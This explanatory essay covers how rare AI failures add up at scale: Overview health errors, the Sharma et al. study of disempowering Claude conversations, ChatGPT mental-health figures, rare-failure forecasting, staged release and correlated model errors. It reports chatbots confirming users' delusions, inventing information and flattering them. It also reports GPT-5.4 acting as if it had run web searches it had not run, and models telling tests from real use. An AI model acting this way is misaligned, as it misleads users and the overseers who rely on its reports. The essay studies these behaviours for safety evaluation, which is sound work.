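Their results on accuracy are more worrying than Oumi's, because a mistake about health can do serious damage. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions to Google and used an AI model to mark the Overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer should include and avoid. In 2,065 cases the list included a specific error to avoid, such as advice to check a drug's level in the blood every two weeks when the level could become toxic within days. More than a fifth of the Overviews contained such an error. However, most of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost were for omissions.

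These questions came from a test of chatbots and were longer than typical searches, and the lists favoured fuller answers than an Overview gives. So it would be wrong to multiply 22 percent by the number of health searches. But the rate is high enough to matter to a single user with a complicated medical question.

### Conversations that could mislead

A wrong date is easy to check, but a chatbot can also do harm by agreeing with someone too readily. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They define an exchange as disempowering to the extent that it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, value judgements less authentic or actions less consistent with the user's own values.

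The study covered 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models classified the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe".

Severe "reality distortion potential" occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, Claude did things such as confirming a user's delusion about a government plot or supplying invented information. Severe cases in which users left their moral judgements or many of their decisions to Claude were rarer still. Somebody who read 1,000 conversations would expect to find fewer than one severe case of reality distortion potential, and rare failures in general are difficult to forecast for this reason.

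Sharma and colleagues then calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. This assumes that the chatbot would have Claude's rate, but the researchers expect rates to vary substantially between companies. Rates also vary by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software, which made up some 40 percent of Claude's use. A chatbot used less for programming and more for personal advice would have a higher average rate even if it answered exactly as Claude does. As in the prevention paradox, the many moderate cases may do more harm in total than the few severe ones.

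Classification errors matter more when the thing counted is rare. If the larger model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would be 0.05 percent of all conversations, about two thirds of the reported 0.076 percent. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is good agreement for describing broad patterns, but the model could still have confused "moderate" with "severe" many times. The screening model missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the reported rate too low.

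### Potential harm and actual harm

The 76,000 conversations are cases in which harm could occur. Sharma and colleagues compare Claude's position to that of a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls access to medicines. The doctor could mislead the patient but usually does not. A conversation with Claude does no harm of this kind if the user ignores the bad advice.

The researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would give 48,000 and 18,000 cases a day. The researchers checked for actual harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the 48,000 are not a subset of the 76,000.

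Some of these users ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Others sent messages that Claude had written and then told it "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think their rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not return to the conversation to say so, and others may never realise they were misled. But the signs do not prove that Claude caused the harm, because somebody who already believed in a conspiracy might have confronted the supposed conspirators anyway.

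In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was below average only when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not their own.

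When a kettle is faulty, buyers can complain and the maker can then fix it. This safeguard works for many ordinary products, but it is weaker when an AI system leaves someone with a false belief they are pleased with, because they have no reason to complain. A company that trains its model on user ratings may also reinforce the behaviour that produced the belief. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in a model that Anthropic trained to predict which answers people prefer. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing from more answers did not make such replies much more or less common.

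### Signs of mental illness among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress. The company found possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users and 0.01 percent of messages, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. About 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 and 0.15 percent correspond to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

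A further 0.15 percent showed signs of emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which adds that OpenAI called the figures rough estimates and said the categories overlap. Adding the figures would therefore count some people more than once. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the larger groups consist of the same people and include everyone in the smaller ones, to about 3 million, if nobody belongs to more than one group.

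These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, which would be about 2.7 million people in a group of 800 million. The comparison is loose, since most people with schizophrenia would not reveal it in a week of messages, and psychosis and mania have other causes. Still, OpenAI could have found 560,000 such users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's health.

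Estimating ChatGPT's effect requires knowing how many of the same people would have shown these signs without it. If 0.06 percent would have, ChatGPT accounts for the other 0.01 percent, or 80,000 people. If 0.08 percent would have, ChatGPT has helped 80,000 people. OpenAI's figures are compatible with both. Comparing heavy users with light users would not show which is correct, because people may use a chatbot more when they are already unwell or lonely.

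An experiment can separate these explanations if researchers decide at random who uses the chatbot and how. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) discusses a four-week study by Fang and colleagues that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation but let them choose how much to use the chatbot. The assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes the researchers measured. People who used the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but their problems may have led them to use it more.

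Even if the base-rate objection is right and ChatGPT causes no suicidal thoughts, OpenAI is still responsible for how the chatbot replies to the about 1.2 million people a week who may be expressing them. If 1 percent received a dangerous reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. OpenAI said that an update had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its standards, but the number that remain depends on how many there were before.

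### Build-up within one user

So far the total has come from adding up small harms to separate users, but harm can also build up in one person. If 100 million people each receive one slightly flattering answer, probably very little happens. If the same number of answers goes to 1 million people, 100 each, some may come to hold views that no single answer would have given them.

Li and colleagues argue that safety tests tend to overlook this second possibility. They imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer would approve it. But over many conversations, the chatbot may learn which explanations the user accepts and make it harder for the user to consider others. The effect depends on the order of the replies and on what the chatbot remembers between sessions, and a later reply can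 undo the effect of earlier ones.

The formula for a stock pollutant gives a rough idea of when this would matter. Suppose that each conversation raises a person's confidence in a false belief by one point, and that a share of the accumulated confidence fades before the next conversation, perhaps because friends disagree. If 20 percent fades, confidence levels off at 5 points, but if only 2 percent fades, it levels off at 50. Someone who talks to the chatbot instead of to friends could therefore end up far more misled than another user who gets the same answers. Real beliefs do not follow a rule this simple, but the example shows why testing single replies cannot settle whether long use is safe.

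Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of build-up within conversations. Reality distortion potential usually increased as a conversation went on, with users seeking confirmation and then building on it. When users asked for moral verdicts or handed over decisions, the level more often stayed stable. The researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

Evidence on longer-term effects is thin and mixed. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. They also cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Much of their argument rests on social media, where people who receive approval for expressing moral outrage, for example, become more likely to express it again. They present this as a guide to what researchers should measure and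 do not claim that chatbots have the same effects.

The main objection Li and colleagues consider is that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They reply that the evidence required should match the product's purpose, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less than a permanent personal adviser. Privacy is a harder problem, because detecting a pattern over months may require a company to keep the conversations that users would most want it to delete. Li and colleagues suggest limiting how much data companies collect and how long they keep it, which would protect users but make slow changes harder to detect.

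### From many disruptions to a catastrophe

Li and colleagues build on the work of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguished two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. In the "decisive" case, a very powerful AI system causes the catastrophe in one overwhelming event. In the "accumulative" case, AI causes many lesser disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses, which worsen one another and gradually weaken the institutions that would normally repair the damage. Society then collapses after a shock that it would have survived if it had been healthy.

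Sharma and colleagues discuss a related argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people may slowly lose influence over the economy and culture as AI takes over work in both, even without a final shock. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could begin when teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, if the people in those teams have already stopped acting on their own values.

Kasirzadeh's argument holds only if the many small harms interact and there is a threshold beyond which society cannot recover. Otherwise, billions of trivial errors could continue indefinitely without threatening civilisation, just as a river can absorb a steady flow of waste below its capacity. Both conditions are possible, but the error counts for Overviews and the rates for Claude and ChatGPT are not evidence for either.

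Societies also repair damage and adapt. After a wave of fraud, banks change their procedures, and people who have been misled by a chatbot may trust the next answer less. If societies repair harms as fast as they occur, the harms do not build up, however many there are. Even a serious decline in trust or employment would be far less severe than extinction or a permanent collapse, and societies have recovered from wars and depressions that did enormous damage.

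A defender of the argument can reply that past recoveries depended on institutions that AI may weaken, and that a threshold can stay hidden until it is too late, as one did over Antarctica. This is a good reason to look for warning signs, but it is no substitute for evidence, because almost any technology might have a hidden threshold. One useful sign would be how long institutions take to recover from disruptions of similar size. If courts, banks and electoral authorities took longer after each one, that would support the case for accumulation considerably more than any count of errors could.

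## Rare failures that small tests miss

Researchers measured the error rates of AI Overviews and Claude when millions of people were already using them. A company deciding whether to release a product has to rely on tests, and it can run far fewer tests than the product will have uses.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose that each use of a product fails with probability p, independently of the others. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

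P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a product fails once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has only a 1 percent chance of revealing the problem. In a million uses, at least one failure is almost certain. When failures are rare, the chance of seeing at least one depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, which is the number of uses multiplied by the probability of failure per use.

| Expected failures (n × p) | Chance of at least one |
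|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

It is easy to confuse the expected number of failures with the chance of at least one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully. It would give one harmful answer a day on average, but none on about 37 percent of days.

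The same formula shows how much a clean test can rule out. If n tests produce no failures, p could still be above zero, but a high p would make the clean result unlikely. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

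p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and said it is valid when there are more than 30 patients.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that is 30,000 failures a day. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. The company would need 300 million clean tests, equal to three days of real use, to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

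Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied similar arithmetic to eight sets of AI safety tests and concluded that they are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean prompts, and AdvBench, a widely used public set, has 520. But a clean result on all 520 would be weak evidence that a new model had cut the harm rate from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, because it would occur 59 percent of the time at the higher rate and 77 percent of the time at the lower one.

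Better tests can provide more evidence than additional prompts. Kaur imagines a team of testers whose attack would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed attack by this team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1 percent example. The attack has to work much less often on safe models, because one that breaks every model can't distinguish the dangerous ones from the safe ones.

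### A diabetes drug

Drug trials can also miss rare harms. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), an application to sell a new drug typically covers 1,000 to 3,000 people who have taken it. Most drugs later withdrawn for liver damage had caused death or a liver transplant in at most one patient in 10,000.

Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, went on sale in the United States in March 1997. By the end of February 2000, about 1.92 million patients had taken it, and the FDA and the manufacturer had received reports of 83 cases of liver failure, or one per 23,000 patients. At that rate, a trial of 3,000 people would have had a 12 percent chance of including at least one case. The drug left the US market in March 2000.

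Some of those patients might have had liver failure anyway. By one estimate, liver failure with no known cause affects fewer than one person in a million each year. The patients had taken troglitazone for a total of 1.6 million years, so one or two cases would have been expected without the drug. A liver specialist judged that the drug had possibly or probably caused 49 of the 83. The excess was therefore roughly 30 to 50 cases per million patient-years.

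However, people with diabetes may have a higher normal rate than the general population. *A cohort study of the incidence of serious acute liver injury* found 0.10 cases of liver failure or serious injury per 1,000 patient-years on troglitazone, compared with 0.08 to 0.15 on other diabetes drugs. The study had only 35 cases across all drugs and counted serious injuries together with failures, so it could have missed a difference in failures alone. The size of the excess remains uncertain even with this much data, and a trial of 3,000 people could not have measured it.

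The trials did contain a warning. A review cited in a bibliography from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) counted at least two apparent liver injuries in trials before the drug's release and at least eight more within a year of it, some of them fatal. The FDA advises companies to look for milder injuries of this kind. For every ten cases in which a drug damages the liver enough to raise bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver removes, there tends to be about one fatal injury or transplant. Trials of dilevalol, a blood pressure drug, found two such cases in about 1,000 patients, which implies one severe injury in 5,000. A trial of that size would miss the severe injury about four times out of five, but the two milder cases gave enough warning. The United States did not approve dilevalol, and a study in Portugal, where it was on sale, found fatal liver injury.

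Regulators also apply the rule of three to side effects that appear only after approval. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, guidance tells companies to base the stated frequency on three divided by the number of trial patients, instead of on the rate of reports, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. With 3,000 trial patients, the stated frequency would be up to one in 1,000, which is 23 times the reported rate of liver failure on troglitazone.

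### Forecasting from near misses

An AI system can also come close to failing. A chatbot's answers vary by chance, so it may refuse a request many times and then comply. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model complied with 1.6 percent of them when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when they drew 10,000 answers to each request.

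In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast failures across many more queries than they tested. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces a particular behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the query, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to a specific answer.

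When n different queries each get one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The largest probabilities often account for most of this. Suppose that 999 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million and one query has a probability of one in ten. The 999 together have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a failure, while the single query has a 10 percent chance. Higher volume makes it more likely that such a query will turn up. (Many small probabilities can also add up, and Jones and colleagues found cases where the total risk was high although no single query was very risky.)

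The next step is to estimate how large the top probability will be among far more queries than the test contained. Here Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. For many kinds of data, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of them, the Gumbel distribution, applies. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and let S be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the relationship should then be close to a straight line:

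log S = a × ψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. An invented example shows what this means for the probabilities themselves:

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability at or above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test of 1,000 queries |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test of 1,000 queries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

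The number of zeros in the odds halves at each step, from eight (one in 100,000,000) to four, then two, then one (one in ten). None of the 1,000 test queries was likely to produce a failure, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include about one that produces a failure one time in ten.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, made forecasts from a small part of each set, and compared them with the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts of the largest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were. About 34 percent of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent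 of the time.

The forecasts' average error was a factor of about 50, so those that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by well over a thousand. These errors were mostly in forecasts of the tiny probability that a model would produce one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error in that experiment was a factor of about 1.5.

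The simulated releases were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test. Using 10,000 tests to forecast a single day of 100 million uses would mean extending the line to a release 10,000 times as large as the test. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. This assumption fails if people find new uses for a model, or if attackers study it and change their approach.

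### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

The test prompts and the held-out prompts came from the same collection, but a shared distribution does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a forecast can be far too low when the test happens to miss a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 10,000 uses an especially effective trick, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include it. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast line does not account for the trick.

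Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores lie closer to a straight line. On the WildChat prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. But a developer could also make a forecast more accurate by making the model worse. In one experiment without safeguards, a model had to keep a password secret. The forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their main method therefore blocks training signals that would raise a risk score.

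Other researchers have found ways to measure the individual probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another such method, whose estimates could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need as few as 200 queries to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. Their prompts are artificial, however, and they warn against treating the results as rates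 in real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, make tests resemble real use by taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details and having the new model write the next reply. This also makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

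Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of 1,700. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which they think engineers can fix. Over all 20 kinds, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it did better on the kinds whose rates changed substantially.

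A realistic test can still be too small. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably not reveal a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 9.5 percent. The simulation could supply the realistic queries that Jones and colleagues' extrapolation method needs, and the method could extend the simulation's results to rarer events. Neither would find a failure that depends on a new feature, such as access to a user's bank account, if nobody used that feature in the old conversations.

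### Releasing in stages

A company can also learn from the release itself. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), the economist Joshua Gans notes that the unintended consequences of new technologies are often hard to reverse. He recommends experimenting with AI on a small scale while it is still possible to limit the damage, and making its adoption easier to undo. A general pause would also limit damage, but it would delay the benefits for everyone.

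The rule of three shows how much it can help to expand in stages. A company that goes straight from 10,000 clean tests to 100 million uses a day may cause 30,000 failures on the first day. It could instead expand tenfold at a time, continuing only if the last stage was clean. After n clean uses, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so the next 10 × n uses should cause no more than about 30 failures on average, whatever n is. Getting from 10,000 uses to 100 million takes four steps. For software with harms that appear at once, each step might last a few days, and the delay would be a small drawback.

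This works only if somebody notices the failures and is prepared to stop. If troglitazone caused liver failure in one of every 23,000 patients, giving it to 70,000 people would have had a 95 percent chance of producing at least one case. Doctors reported liver injuries in the first year, but the drug stayed on sale in the United States for two more years. Chatbot failures may be harder to notice, because people who are pleased with a false answer do not report it.

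Choosing the early users at random would reveal some hidden harms, because everyone else would serve as a comparison group. This could help settle whether ChatGPT causes signs of psychosis or mania or only attracts people who already have them. If 0.06 percent of people show such signs without the chatbot and 0.07 percent with it, a study would need about a million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Volunteers would work less well than randomly chosen users, because people who sign up early may differ from those who come later.

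A limited release is therefore good at revealing harms that affect individual users soon after use and are common enough to show up among the early users. It also provides realistic queries for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who suggest updating the forecasts as use grows.

Some harms depend on total volume, and a limited release will not show them even if the company watches every user closely. A complaints office with a fixed capacity may keep up during a trial and fall behind only at full volume. A bias peculiar to one screening program does limited damage until most employers use that program. Attackers may ignore a product until it has enough users to be worth the effort. Harm that builds up slowly may not show until the trial is over, and failures with a shared cause may all be absent from a small release and then occur together.

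The company can detect some of these harms by releasing the product first to everyone in a few towns rather than to 1 percent of people everywhere. The number of users might be the same, but only the town release would show what happens when a whole school or local job market uses the product. It would still miss harms that depend on worldwide volume, such as ozone loss.

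## Shared batches, shared models and failures that coincide

A factory can repeat one mistake in everything it makes that day, while workshops tend to make different mistakes at different times. The factory's failures therefore occur together, even if its average failure rate is the same as the workshops'.

### Salmonella in ice cream

In September 1994 the Minnesota Department of Health noticed a rise in infections with *Salmonella enteritidis*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and fever. It received reports of 80 confirmed cases in three weeks, compared with 96 in all of 1993, according to a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Outbreak of Salmonella enteritidis Associated with Nationally Distributed Ice Cream Products*. Investigators asked 15 patients and 15 neighbours of similar age what they had eaten. Eleven patients and two neighbours had eaten Schwan's ice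 cream. The company stopped production on 7 October. Its plant had been making about 400,000 gallons a week, mostly for home delivery across the country.

Hennessy, Hedberg and colleagues (1996), in *A national outbreak of Salmonella enteritidis infections from ice cream*, estimated that 224,000 people fell ill, or 6.6 percent of those who ate the product, which implies that about 3.4 million people ate it. Outbreak Database's *1994 Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Enteritidis Infections Linked to Schwan's Ice Cream* lists only 593 laboratory-confirmed cases, which is about one in 380 of the estimated total.

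The bacteria probably came from raw eggs. The plant's liquid base was pasteurised (heated to kill bacteria) before tanker trailers delivered it, but some of those tankers had carried unpasteurised egg on their previous trip. The evidence is indirect. Hennessy and colleagues found no salmonella in 204 samples from the tankers or 157 from the plant, but the ice cream linked to illness contained a higher share of base from tankers that had just carried eggs.

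A trace of contamination was enough. Vought and Tatini (1998), in *Salmonella enteritidis contamination of ice cream associated with a 1994 multistate outbreak*, tested nine containers and found between 0.004 and 0.46 bacteria per gram, or from one in 250 grams to one in about two grams. (They took these counts 14 weeks after production, so the ice cream may have held more when people ate it.)

In *Emerging Foodborne Diseases* (1997), Robert Tauxe of the CDC contrasts this kind of outbreak with the traditional one, in which a cook makes a mistake before a church supper or a wedding. The dose is high, many guests fall ill, and everyone soon knows about it. Tauxe explains that light contamination of a widely sold product may go unnoticed, because each district sees only a few more cases than usual. Health officials detected the ice cream outbreak only because cases surged in one part of southern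 Minnesota. Teaching customers kitchen hygiene could not have prevented it, because they had done nothing wrong.

Most food poisoning still comes from scattered cases. CDC estimated at the time that salmonella caused about 2 million illnesses a year in the United States, so even this outbreak equaled only about 11 percent of a year's total. Preventing scattered cases offered the larger reduction in illness, but hospitals and food companies had more reason to worry about the outbreak.

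### The same average, a wider range

A formula shows how much difference a shared cause makes. Suppose that N units each fail with probability p, and let r be the correlation between the failures of any two of them. When r is 0 the units fail independently, and when r is 1 either all of them fail or none do. The mean number of failures is N × p, whatever r is. The variance, which measures how widely the number ranges around that mean, is

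variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

Each unit adds p × (1 − p) to the variance, and each pair adds more if its members tend to fail together. There are far more pairs than units when N is large, so even a weak correlation matters. If N is 10,000, a correlation r of 0.0001 doubles the variance.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret than the variance because it is in the same units as the mean. With 10,000 units and a failure rate of 1 percent, the mean number of failures is 100.

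| How the 10,000 units are made | Mean failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit fails independently | 100 | 10 |
| 100 independent workshops make 100 units each, with r = 0.1 inside each workshop | 100 | 33 |
| One factory makes them all, with r = 0.1 | 100 | 315 |

Because the number of failures can't be negative, a standard deviation of 315 around a mean of 100 indicates a process that usually goes well and occasionally goes very badly. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 units a day from one tank of ingredients, and the tank is contaminated on one day in 11. On those days 1,100 units (11 percent) fail, and on the other days none do. The mean is still 100 a day, and r is almost exactly 0.1.

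An inspector who spent a week at this factory would have about an even chance of seeing no failures, whereas a week in the workshops would almost certainly reveal some. The rule of three, which gave an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test, assumes that units fail independently. Seventy thousand clean units from seven tanks therefore provide little more evidence about contamination than seven clean tests would.

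Higher volume doesn't solve the problem either. For a million independent units, the standard deviation is only 1 percent of the mean, which is why an insurer with many unrelated customers can predict its costs. But if the correlation between units, r, is 0.1, the standard deviation remains more than three times the mean however large N becomes.

### One algorithm for every employer

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman apply similar reasoning to decisions about people. Suppose an employer's screening program rejects good applicants for a silly reason, such as the layout of their CVs. Creel and Hellman argue that this usually doesn't wrong the applicants, since employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently, and the applicants can try elsewhere. But if every employer uses the same program, the same people are shut out everywhere. Creel and Hellman think exclusion on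 that scale needs a justification that a silly reason can't provide. The problem can arise even if the program treats racial groups and the sexes equally.

Suppose ten employers each have a 40 percent chance of rejecting a suitable applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in 10,000. If they all use the same program, and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 40 percent. The average number of rejections is four in both cases.

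Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, for this dependence on the same or similar algorithms. Creel and Hellman propose adding variety to reduce it. Several models may be equally accurate overall but reject different people, so an employer could pick one at random for each decision with little or no loss of accuracy.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues, 2026) uses data from about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. The vendor kept an applicant's results for 330 days, so different employers often judged an applicant by the same results.

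Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent received no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8 percent, so if the decisions had been independent, these figures would have been about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. Rejection rates varied between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would explain.

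Some of the excess may be deserved, because good judges would also repeatedly reject an applicant who lacks a skill that every employer wants. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing.

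When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, no applicant was rejected by all of them, and each was recommended by at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed to apply to 25 positions to have a 99.9 percent chance of at least one recommendation, compared with ten if the models had been independent. Having to apply to fifteen more positions is a real burden on job seekers, but much less severe than being shut out of work altogether.

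### Objections to the monoculture argument

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms employers use. Suppose two firms each want one worker, and Ana, Ben and Cleo apply. If both firms use a ranking that puts Ana first, Ben second and Cleo third, the first firm hires Ana and the second hires Ben. If the second firm has its own ranking and prefers Cleo, it hires her instead of Ben, so one person goes without a job either way.

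This objection is strong where places are fixed but weaker for loans, because a bank can often lend to everyone who passes its test. A shared mistake may therefore reduce the number of loans as well as change who gets them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that when every firm hires everyone above a fixed score, applicants have a better chance of being hired if the algorithms vary. They add that this amounts to assuming there are more jobs.

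They also suggest that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. The pymetrics data only partly support this. Having one vendor made the study possible, but the problem was not visible in the vendor's overall figures. Across all positions, the recommendation rate for Black applicants was 90 percent of the rate for white applicants, above the 80 percent that US regulators use as a rough test. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6 percent failed the test for Black applicants.

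Another reply is that employers could combine many algorithms into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged the firms' separate estimates chose the best workers, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Averaging improves accuracy but does not help a person whom the average undervalues, so it does not fully answer Creel and Hellman.

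Hedden and Raghavan think the best remaining objection is that people who share all their information may stop experimenting too soon. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate's profile, a platform may stop showing it to anyone. In their simulations, 1,000 people in turn chose whichever of two options had the better record so far. Together they identified the better option more often when they were split into groups that did not see each other's results, because an unlucky start for that option in one group did not discourage the others from choosing it.

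### How often language models make the same mistake

Variety helps only if the alternatives really differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. In a second comparison, with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

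Models from the same company were more alike, and more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did.

A newer test found even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. When 15 models voted, the majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

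Some of this agreement is harmless or even misleading. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others, to people as well as to models, or the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and attributes such agreement to a flawed test.

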